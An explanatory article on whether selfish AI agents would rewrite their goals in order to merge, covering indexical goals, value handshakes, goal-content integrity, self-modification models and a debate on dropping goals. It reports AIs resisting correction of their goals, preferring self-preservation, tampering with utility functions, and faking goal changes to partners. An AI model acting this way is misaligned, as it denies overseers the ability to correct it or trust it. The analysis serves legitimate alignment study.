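# Would selfish AI agents adopt impersonal goals in order to merge?

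## What is a selfish goal, and why does it stand in the way of merging?

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on the outcomes it expects. Two agents with different goals often get in each other's way, and they use up resources on guarding what they have, bargaining and sometimes fighting. Since at least 2008, writers on AI have discussed a solution that is not available to people, which is for two AI systems to merge. They could hand their resources to a single agent with an agreed combination of their goals, or turn themselves into agents with that combined goal.

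Merging is a simple idea when one system wants paperclips and the other wants staples. It is harder when each system cares only about itself, because "my own resources" refers to different things for each, and a merged agent cannot just adopt the phrase. A selfish system would have to rewrite its goal before it could merge, and it is unclear whether it would agree to. Merging may get it more of what it wants now, but after the rewrite it will no longer want exactly the same thing.

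Decision theorists describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. Since actions rarely have certain results, for each action the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Suppose an agent scores outcomes by the tonnes of steel it ends up with. A safe deal for 40 tonnes has an expected utility of 40. A gamble with an even chance of 100 tonnes or nothing has an expected utility of 50, so the agent gambles. If later tonnes mattered less to it than earlier ones, so that 40 tonnes still scored 40 but 100 tonnes scored only 70, the gamble's expected utility would be 35 and the agent would take the deal.

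These scores have no natural unit, since doubling them all would leave the agent's choices unchanged. This is harmless for one agent alone, but nobody can add up two agents' scores without first deciding how much a point for one counts relative to a point for the other.

### One instruction, two goals

A utility function takes states of the world as its input, and selfish goals fit this format badly. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, demonstrated this with two copies of a program that share an environment and have a goal such as "gain resources". Each copy pushes the world towards states in which it has the resources itself. By Skalse's definition, the copies are therefore optimising different utility functions, even though they run the same code.

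Suppose two systems, A and B, both run the instruction "maximise my resources". If A holds ten units and B holds none, A's score is 10 and B's is 0. Robert Miles, in a comment on Skalse's post, traced the difference to the word "my", which refers to whichever agent is running the code. Until someone specifies that agent, the instruction does not assign numbers to states of the world. Another commenter gave the example of two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because each wants them in their own wallet.

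The code need not contain any such word. Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward signal, and two systems with identical code will each work for their own signal, which is physically separate from the other's. One participant in the discussion suggested that a difference in location is enough, so that two identical worms in different spots have different goals. Another objected that the worms might have the same goal and take different actions to reach it. Two agents have the same goal if they would rank outcomes alike. Two machines whose goal is a clean lake will scoop up different rubbish if they work from opposite shores, but they rank the possible states of the lake the same way. A and B rank distributions of resources differently, so their goals differ.

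A goal that refers to whoever holds it is called indexical, or more plainly, selfish. An impersonal goal gives no special place to its holder, so all who hold it rank outcomes alike. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* compared indexical goals to file offsets, which are numbers that specify how far into a file some piece of data is. If someone copies the number to a computer with different files, it points to different data, but if they move the whole computer, it still points to the same data. Similarly, a selfish goal copied from one agent into another refers to the new agent instead of the original.

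Moral philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a test that Thomas Nagel proposed in 1970, in which one writes the reason as a general principle about any person p and checks whether the condition mentions p. "If it will make someone happy, p has reason to do it" is neutral. "If it will make p's friend happy, p has reason to do it" is relative, since the relevant friend changes with the person. Egoism, on which each person has reason to promote their own welfare, is agent-relative, and utilitarianism, on which welfare counts no matter whose it is, is agent-neutral. Derek Parfit asked instead whether a theory gives everyone common aims or gives different people different aims. His version is more useful for mergers, because a merged agent needs an aim that both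 parties can devote their resources to.

How might a machine come to have a selfish goal in the first place? Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on decision theory, listed three designs in *Where do selfish values come from?*:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that maximises the reward it receives, is of this type.
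- The agent has a fixed utility function over states of the world, and its designers write a detailed description of that very agent into the function when they create it.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about those who have not made the same observation.

Unlike the other designs, the one with a written description has a goal that contains no "me" to interpret, so anyone could read it and know which system it favours.

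### Merging and the value handshake

The proposal that AI systems might merge goes back at least to a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which begins with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts and of deals missed because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation have different interests from its owners.

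Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought that merging would appeal to them much more than it does to firms. They could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have the agreed goal as its own, so the founders would need to check that goal only once, while building it, and nobody would have to keep supervising it. Dai expected this check to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, though how far such checks can go is a large problem in itself.

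Agents that can modify themselves could merge without building a new AI. Each would adopt the combined utility function and keep its old body, provided that someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the agreement. Dai reasoned that if merging is this easy, any society of AIs might merge step by step into a singleton, one agent that acts for all. With self-modification alone, though, the process might stop at two large groups, since nobody would be left to act as the third party between them.

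The comparison with corporations is an analogy, and Dai did not put numbers on any of the costs. The founders still have to bargain once, over the weights in the average, and because utilities have no common unit, there is no obvious neutral starting point. After that, the new agent handles each new opportunity without negotiation.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the idea more vivid and gave a way to set the weights. The entry on "values handshakes" on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, takes its example from his post *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet they could fight, but the loser might be wiped out, the winner might be left too weak to face a third party, and both would have put resources into weapons instead of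 paperclips or thumbtacks. A losing superintelligence might also do something desperate. And if both can predict who would win, they would learn nothing from fighting. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of victory, they can both rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander published the post on April Fool's Day, which left room to deny being serious, as Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* remarks. The reasoning does not depend on the date, but it is only a thought experiment.

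Alexander's two AIs could also sign a treaty and take half the universe each. To see why a merger might be better, suppose there are two deposits of 100 tonnes. A tonne from the northern deposit makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a tonne from the southern one makes one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each deposit, they make 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. A merged agent might give each paperclip a weight of 0.6 and each thumbtack a weight of 0.4. A northern tonne then scores 1.8 as paperclips and 0.4 as a thumbtack, while a southern tonne scores 0.6 as a paperclip and 1.2 as thumbtacks. The merged agent therefore makes only paperclips in the north and only thumbtacks in the south, for a total of 300 each. The treaty partners could get the same result if the paperclip maker traded its half of the southern deposit for the other AI's half of the northern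 one, but they would have to discover the swap, agree on its terms and trust each other to carry it out.

A weighted average does not always serve both sides so well. If every tonne made either one paperclip or one thumbtack, the same weights would lead the merged agent to make only paperclips rather than a 60–40 mix. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes cases in which one AI would refuse to merge on such terms.

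### What "me" refers to after a merger

Paperclips, staples and thumbtacks are convenient examples because everyone means the same thing by them. A paperclip counts as one whoever makes it, so the paperclip AI can accept being replaced by a successor that will make more. Now suppose A and B, who each want to maximise "my resources", try to merge in the same way.

If A and B average the text of their goals, half of "my resources" plus half of "my resources" comes to "my resources". Although A and B seem to agree perfectly, "my" now refers to C, the new AI that runs the instruction. A and B would have handed everything they own to an agent whose goal is to keep it. The mathematical average does not exist yet because, as Miles explained, neither goal assigns numbers to outcomes until someone says who "me" is.

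So the parties must fix the reference before they average. Write r(A) for the resources that A has in a given outcome and r(B) for those that B has. Then C can maximise

w × r(A) + (1 − w) × r(B),

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for A's weight. This is an ordinary utility function. It gives every outcome a number, and the number stays the same whichever system does the calculating.

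Selfish goals still raise a difficulty that paperclips do not, because it is unclear what counts as A's resources after A has transferred all its assets to C. If A has shut down, perhaps nothing does, and r(A) is zero in every outcome that C could bring about. A and B would need to agree on something that C can increase, such as an account that C fills for A's use, or the hardware on which A keeps running as a beneficiary. For some selfish goals, even this would not work. Miles phrased the instruction in terms of resources "that I have control over", and an agent that wants control in the strict sense loses it by handing its assets to C, however generously C treats it afterwards. Such an agent would do better with Dai's other method, in which each party keeps its assets and modifies itself, though whether the modified A still counts as the "I" in A's old goal depends on how the goal defines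 A.

### Three replacements for a selfish goal

Fixing the reference of "me" in a goal is different from changing the goal to caring about someone else. The two changes are easy to confuse because both remove the word "my". There are three replacements to distinguish.

A could name itself and pursue "resources for system A", as in Dai's design with the written description. A selfish agent has little reason to resist this change, because it keeps the same ranking of outcomes as long as the description fits A and nothing else. Dai expected an agent whose values shift with its observations to make the change on its own, because a fixed copy of its present values would serve those values better than letting them drift. Some theories also require goals in this form. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looks best before it takes its own observations into account,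 uses utility functions that cannot refer to an unexplained "me". *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) counts indexical values among the field's unsolved problems. Such values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent may want to change them when it examines itself, and the theory avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent has none.

Naming A and B in their goals does not bring them together, however, because A still wants resources for A and B still wants resources for B. The goal "resources for system A" passes Nagel's test for neutrality, since it does not refer back to whoever holds it. If B adopted it too, the two would agree about everything, but B would work only for A's benefit. A merger therefore requires a goal that both parties could share and that each has some reason to accept.

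Dai and Alexander had in mind replacing the selfish goals with a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. This goal still names A and B, but it counts both, and both can hold it at once. A third possibility is a fully impersonal goal such as total welfare, which names no one and counts everyone who could be better or worse off.

The table compares the goals on three outcomes. It assumes that a unit of resources gives one unit of welfare to whoever has it, and that A and B have equal weights.

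| Goal | A has 10, B has 0, others have 0 | A has 6, B has 6, others have 0 | A has 1, B has 1, others have 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My resources", when A holds it | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| "Resources for system A" | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Half of A's resources plus half of B's | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 12 | 22 |

The selfish goal and the named goal give every outcome the same score. The weighted sum ranks the even split above the outcome in which A has everything, and total welfare favors the outcome in which A and B are nearly destitute and strangers do well. Only adopting the weighted sum or total welfare would change what A wants, so people who ask whether a selfish agent would give up its goal to merge must mean one of these two changes.

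For two selfish agents with nobody else to consider, the weighted sum seems a much smaller sacrifice than total welfare, which would commit A to helping third parties who have offered it nothing in return. The difference shrinks as the number of partners grows. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has examined cooperation between agents who reason so similarly that each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will too. In a large enough universe, there could be vast numbers of these agents, and Oesterheld argued that to get the full gains from trade they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all participants' utility functions. With that many partners, the sum begins to resemble an impersonal goal, but it still leaves out anyone who is not a partner, and selfish agents would have no obvious motive to include them.

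### What there is to gain: the prisoner's dilemma

A standard game shows the size of the prize, and its numbers are small enough to carry in one's head. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave it the name of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to stay silent, which helps the other, or to confess, which helps the one who confesses at the other's expense. Game theorists call the moves "cooperate" and "defect". With the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and with A and B as the players, the game looks like this:

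| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting is better for A whatever B does. If B cooperates with probability q, A's expected utility is 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, which is larger for every q. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

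Agents don't have to be selfish in the everyday sense for this result to hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the payoffs can stand for any goals, so a paperclip AI and a staple AI can face the same dilemma. They need a way to make cooperation binding, and merging is one way to do that. Selfish agents need this just as much, but they must also find a goal that a merged agent could hold.

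Now suppose that A and B both replace their goals with the equally weighted sum, shown in the last column of the table. When B cooperates, the sum is 6 if A cooperates and 5 if A defects. When B defects, the sum is 5 if A cooperates and 2 if A defects. Cooperating is now better for A whatever B does, just as defecting was before. The same is true for B, so both cooperate, and each gets 3 by its old selfish goal instead of 1. But if only A changes its goal, B defects and A gets 0 by its old goal, so the gain depends on both making the change.

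The case for merging is that each agent gains two points, but the new goal will also guide later choices. Suppose the merged agent must later choose between 4 units for each party and 9 units for B alone. The sums are 8 and 9, so it gives the 9 to B, and A gets nothing, whereas under its old goal A would have held out for the 4. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its goal as it is. This tendency is called goal-content integrity. A selfish agent considering a merger must therefore weigh the gains from cooperation against the loss of the one agent that works only for its present goal.

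## Why would an agent refuse to change its goals?

Suppose A has a button that would rewrite its selfish goal as an equally weighted sum of its own resources and B's. A has to decide whether to press it while it still cares only about itself. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that AI systems will almost always decline such changes. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave the year before, starts from the fact that a system able to edit its own software can change its whole future. Making its algorithms more efficient improves its performance from then on, but if it shifts its goals, even slightly and by accident, it may go on to behave badly by its present standards.

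Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would be as clever as before and therefore good at burning them. An agent that loves books and can foresee this has a strong reason to protect its current goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In steps, the argument is:

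1. An agent chooses between actions by the goals it has when it chooses.
2. Changing its goals is one of these actions, and the main consequence is that its future self will act differently.
3. The future self will work for whatever goals it has then.
4. A future self that shares the agent's present goals will usually do more for them than one that does not.
5. So the agent has a reason, by its present goals, to prevent the change.

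The argument covers only final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. If A finds that trading brings in more resources than mining, it will drop the subgoal of mining. A doesn't have to be attached to its final goal either. It keeps that goal as a means to getting more resources, and will give it up if it finds a better means.

Bostrom thought goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, was in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so a paperclip AI loses little if someone deletes it and runs a copy with the same goal. Survival is harder to separate from goal preservation for a selfish AI, because its copy would pursue the copy's own interests rather than the original's.

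### How general is the argument?

Goal preservation is still on the standard list of things that almost any agent would find useful, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as a commonly suggested candidate. But most of the support for it is informal, and "usually" in step 4 leaves a lot unspecified.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow calculated which choices an agent's desires would favour if they were drawn at random from all possible desires. In one simple case, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about the prize, it never has a reason to accept. An agent that prefers a gets a either way, and one that prefers b gets b only by keeping its desires.

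If the agent also cares about whether its desires change, it compares getting *a* after a change with the better of getting *a* or *b* without one. Gallow showed that such an agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If all three scores come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three, which is a bias towards preservation but far from a certainty.

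Whether an agent would protect its goals also depends on the decision it faces. Gallow described an agent that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want to push only the right one, and pushing the right button makes it want to push only the left one. To keep its goal, the agent would have to avoid the left button, so it would never do what it wants. Gallow did not try to estimate how common such situations are, because there is no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

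Gallow also pointed out that something may be useful to have even though it is irrational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few of them try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, keeping a selfish goal would be useful to A, but A might have to turn down a merger to do so, and would then forgo whatever the merger would have brought.

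The argument that an agent would preserve its goals also has a gap when the agent has several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can help with one goal without helping with the agent's whole set of goals. The same is true of preserving a goal. If A wanted resources and also wanted to live in peace with B, keeping its selfish goal intact might help it get resources but damage the peace, and A would have to know how much each matters to it before it could decide.

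### The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed

Both authors allowed for cases in which an agent would change its goals. Omohundro listed three, and said they all arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world.

One exception is an agent whose goals are about its own goals. Omohundro imagined a system whose goal is to keep its stored utility function at zero for as long as possible, which it would best achieve by overwriting the function with zero. He thought nobody would want to build such a system. Bostrom gave a more natural example, an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.

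Both authors also noted that an agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. For example, A might have detailed rules for ranking deposits on a planet it will almost certainly never reach, and the memory could be worth more to it than the rules. Bostrom added that when an agent's picture of the world changes, it may rewrite an old goal in new concepts, which is closer to translating the goal than to changing it.

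Omohundro's third exception comes from game theory, and he credited it to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the strategic behaviour of AI systems. An agent could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and reveal the function to others. Suppose a thief could take 10 units from A, and hunting the thief down would use up another 4 units and recover nothing. A selfish A would not bother, and a thief who knows this will steal. If A adds a term that makes punishing the thief worth 6 units to it, the hunt becomes worthwhile. A thief who can read the new function stays away, so A keeps its 10 units and never has to spend the 4. Judged by its original goal, A is better off for having changed it. But if the thief misreads the function and steals anyway, A loses 14 units instead of 10.

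Bostrom widened this exception to cover deals. Others may refuse to trade with an agent they cannot trust, so the agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. He added that agents able to modify their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals with one another, which comes close to a merger. He also noted that others may have preferences about an agent's goals, which gives the agent a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a harsher example, in which "criminal" systems accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration.

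People also make choices that they expect to change what they value. Bostrom mentioned adults who decide to have a child without particularly liking children, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. Some may want to become people who care about someone in that way. Others want the experience of being a parent, and their values change as a result. A selfish agent that merged for the gains would resemble the second group, since it would take on the new goal to get something it already wanted.

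In a footnote, Bostrom considered an agent that might adopt an altruistic goal because it reasons about similar agents elsewhere in the way Oesterheld described. He observed that it could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had the goal. That alternative is often unavailable when a partner is nearby and suspicious, because the partner may want to inspect the agent's code rather than rely on its promise to act as if it cared.

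### Three agents and an easier goal

The informal argument assumes that an agent predicts what its changed self would do and judges the result by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that both assumptions are necessary.

At each time step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. The environment responds with an observation, and the utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later scores, multiplying them by a factor γ for every step it has to wait. An agent that scored 1 at every step would have a total value of 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ).

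One example is a general-purpose agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
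- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function but predicts its future moves as if its present way of choosing would continue, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its current utility function and predicts that its future self will act on the new one.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9, so a perfect score forever is worth 10. If the agent plays seriously, it expects 0.5 per step. If it switches to the easy goal, it has no reason to prefer one chess move to another, so it earns only 0.1 per step from the next step on.

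| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent gives every future step a 1 and gets the full 10. Everitt and colleagues proved that no other plan could score higher for such an agent. It might then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, or it might not care about being shut down either. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after the switch, so it sees no difference and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.5 for its current move and 0.1 for each of the nine later ones, a total of 1.4, so it leaves the command alone.

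Only the realistic agent faces a serious choice about merging. A hedonistic agent does not need a partner, because it can give itself a perfect score alone. An ignorant agent might accept almost any terms, because it would expect to keep pursuing its old goal even after agreeing to give it up.

The main theorem, proved by Everitt and colleagues, is that every best plan of a realistic agent is safe, meaning that all later versions of the agent act as well by the original utility function as the original would have. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse by the agent's current utility function in some situation that could actually come up. Keeping its present way of choosing would have a strictly higher expected score, so the agent rejects the successor. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Bill Hibbard had proved earlier that at least one best plan leaves the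 agent unmodified, but this is also true of ignorant agents.

The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent run faster without changing its moves. It also allows a successor that would behave badly in situations that the agent's own choices prevent from arising. It covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that hands out the rewards.

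A realistic agent protects bad goals as much as good ones. If its designers give it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they intend the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

The model's most important assumption for merging is that observations do not depend on the agent's changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues considered this mainly a technical matter. It means that the chess program responds only to the agent's moves, not to its goals. An unchanged agent could therefore make any sequence of moves that a changed one would make and get the same responses from the world, so changing its goals cannot leave the agent better off.

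The assumption fails in a merger because B responds to A's goal as well as its moves. B inspects A's utility function and behaves differently if it finds the agreed one. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unchanged A therefore cannot secure B's cooperation just by copying the moves of a changed A. The chess agent would face the same kind of choice if a sponsor offered it extra rewards for switching goals. It would lose 3.6 points by its current goal if it switched, so a realistic agent would accept any reliable offer worth more than that.

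Nearly all the exceptions on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists are cases that the model excludes. For example, a visible taste for retribution deters a thief because the thief can see it, and deleting an unused part of a utility function helps because it frees memory for other uses. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a realistic agent would refuse to merge. It establishes that such an agent will not make a change that is worse by its current goal than making no change. Whether a merger is such a change depends on how B responds.

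### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted their conclusions to apply to agents with any final goals, so they could rely only on means-rationality. But the paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal for as long as it has it.

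In an example from the debate, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. She never neglects a goal while she has it.

In a forum discussion of the paper, Rhys Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be perfectly rational. He claimed only that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, and did not predict that AI systems will abandon theirs.

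The critics replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides to ignore the button. She still wants a blue wall then, knows there will be no blue wall unless she goes on wanting it, and passes up an easy way to make sure she does. The paper anticipates this reply and calls it the delay objection. It answers that an agent normally may not deprive itself of the means to its goal, but that the goal itself is an exception. By the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it, so the agent has not failed at anything it was trying to do.

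One can check this answer against a standard formulation of means-rationality by the philosopher John Broome, set out in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*. Somewhat simplified, rationality requires a person to intend a means if she intends an end, believes that the end will fail without that means, and believes that the means will fail unless she intends it now. On the first day, Marian intends a blue wall, believes that it depends on her still wanting one tomorrow, and believes that this depends on her deciding now to press the button. She meets every condition, and the rule makes no exception for means that are goals.

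The agent has all of these attitudes at the same time, so the delay objection does not depend on any requirements of rationality that bind a person across time. Ferrero (2012) observed in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that the familiar requirements concern attitudes a person has at the same time, and that it is not obvious that any bind a person across time.

Marian would never be incoherent if she stopped wanting a blue wall at the very moment she decided to ignore the button. On a common reading of the requirement, rationality only rules out intending an end without intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to get out of this combination: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. Giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

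This defends an agent whose goal lapses in an instant, but it is a much weaker defense of an agent that plans a change in advance. A and B would have to negotiate weights, write the new utility function and agree on a time for the switch. During that time, A would still have its selfish goal and could see how the switch would affect that goal. If the merger were bad for the goal and A went ahead anyway, A would be making the ordinary mistake of choosing a worse means over a better one.

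Other readers thought the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, and one of them also makes the agent want cakes from tomorrow on. An agent that counts only today's paperclips is indifferent between them, unlike one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant and that the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal.

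In Southan's example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A reader counted no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she drops it. Southan counted none either way, because on Tuesday the goal is no longer hers. They disagree about what a goal is. For Southan, it is an end that an agent intends to bring about, and it stops mattering once the agent stops intending it. The reader was thinking of a utility function, which on Monday already assigns a value to what happens on Tuesday, whatever Ronya will want by then.

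Writers on merging have in mind expected utility maximisers with a stake in the future. The reader's count is right for these agents, because they score all the consequences of an action by the utility function they have when they choose. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent realistic, and its way of making decisions gives it a reason to preserve its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler may well be right that an intelligent agent need not work like this. One reader suggested that the only alternatives are ignorant and hedonistic agents, but Southan rejected the comparison with hedonistic agents because abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything.

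Another critic doubted that an end counts as a goal if the agent does not mind losing it. Southan replied that a superintelligence might have ends without anything like human attachment to them. He denied that having a final goal is in itself a reason to keep it, whether the agent is an altruist or an egoist. But he allowed that an agent could have other reasons to keep a goal. Dropping it might harm the agent's well-being, if the agent has any, and a pure egoist might want to remain one.

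If the timing problem is sound, a selfish agent is free to rewrite its goal, but it still needs a motive to do so. The obvious motive is the gain from merging, most of which arrives after the rewrite. But if A may ignore later losses to its selfish goal because that goal will no longer be its own, it seems that it should ignore later gains for the same reason. A would then be indifferent to the merger. We can explain why a selfish agent would merge only if its present goal counts what happens after the rewrite, and that includes the losses as well as the gains.

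### How strong is the presumption?

An agent that judges a change of goals by its present goals has a reason to refuse, because a future self with different goals will usually serve the present ones less well. The strength of that reason depends on how differently the two selves would act and on what the agent gains in return for changing. The book lover should refuse to become a book burner for almost any reward. A has less to lose by adopting a goal that gives half its weight to A's own resources, especially if both goals would lead to the same action most of the time.

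The designers could make this presumption absolute by locking the utility function so that the agent cannot edit it, but then the agent would keep its goal only because it had no alternative. Or they could give it a final goal of never acquiring new final goals, weighted so heavily that no amount of resources could make up for breaking it. Such an agent would be the reverse of Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate, and the general argument does not imply that an agent would have that goal.

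A selfish agent could also refuse because of how its goal defines "me". If A's goal counts a future system as A only as long as that system has the same goal, A places no value on anything the rewritten system would gain. A would therefore treat the rewrite as its own death, however large the gains from merging, and would agree to it only if it expected nothing better from carrying on.

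## When would rewriting serve the goal the agent has now?

An agent that judges changes to itself by its current goal will refuse those that score worse than staying as it is and accept those that score better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe when a change might score better. They begin with a story about an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. It has made itself about as intelligent as a person. Its programmers fear that it might one day turn them into paperclips, and they ask what it can do to reassure them.

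The AI considers promising to look after the programmers' interests. But its future self would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It now cares less about paperclips, but it expects to make more of them, since it would make none if the programmers switched it off.

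Miller and colleagues list three conditions that probably account for most changes of this kind:

1. The AI expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
2. The AI cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Condition 1 is enough by itself, but it will rarely hold without the other two. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would gain little from better treatment, and nobody treats an AI better because of a change they cannot see.

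Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can meet condition 1 when others respond to its goal itself and not only to its behaviour. They imagine a villain who holds a gun to the agent's head and has a scanner that can read its goal. Unless the agent changes the goal, the villain will shoot it and destroy everything it values. Pretending to have changed would not help. The example answers the objection that an AI could get the same benefit by changing only its behaviour. Suppose π is the best behaviour by the old goal U, and a new goal would lead to some other behaviour, π′. If π′ scores higher by U than π does, then π was not the best behaviour by U, and the AI could apparently switch to π′ and keep U. But changing U may itself be part of π′, as it is in the villain example. Everitt and colleagues' theorem leaves out such cases by assumption.

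Promises work in much the same way. In a two-round game, Alice first chooses whether to be nice or mean to the AI, and the AI then chooses whether to reward her. Suppose her niceness is worth 10 units to the AI and rewarding her uses up 3. Once Alice has been nice, rewarding her would only reduce the AI's 10 units to 7, so the AI won't do it. Alice foresees this and is mean, which leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI promises the reward and visibly changes its goal to include a large penalty for breaking its word, it will keep the promise, so Alice will be nice and the AI will get 7 units by its old goal.

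An AI that deals with the same partners repeatedly might rely on its reputation instead. Miller and colleagues suspect that reputation is worth less to an agent that can rewrite itself. If others catch it cheating, it can regain their trust by rewriting itself. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and they have less reason to rely on its record. And an AI that could make itself honest but hasn't done so looks suspicious.

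Most economic theory takes preferences as given, but some economists have asked which preferences would benefit those who hold them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled tastes that arise because they help to solve problems of trust. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that machines might choose their preferences deliberately. An agent might adopt new preferences for the next period because it expects that doing so will better satisfy its current ones, for example by changing how others play against it. They offer this as a possibility for economists to study and do not work out when it would happen.

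Rewriting is harder to justify for a selfish agent than for the paperclip AI, whose goal is already impersonal. If the paperclip AI allies with a thumbtack AI and both give half their weight to each product, paperclips lose weight in one utility function and gain it in the other. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences". Every paperclip the partner makes counts in full toward the paperclip AI's original goal. When A and B, who each want resources for themselves, adopt a shared goal, A has to ask how much of what they do afterwards will count as resources for A. It could be half or nothing, so we can't assume from the paperclip case that rewriting would serve A's current goal.

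### How much trust does a merger need?

Suppose A and B would control M units of resources after merging, and a share s of these would have value under A's present goal. If both agents really change their goals, the merger is worth sM to A. If A refuses to merge, it expects its disagreement payoff, d. B might also only pretend to change. A would then work partly for B while B worked only for itself, and A would get a lower payoff, l.

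Let t be the chance that B's change is real. By its present goal, A expects

t × sM + (1 − t) × l

from rewriting. This is more than d when

t > (d − l) / (sM − l),

provided that sM is greater than d. Otherwise A would be no better off even if it were certain of B.

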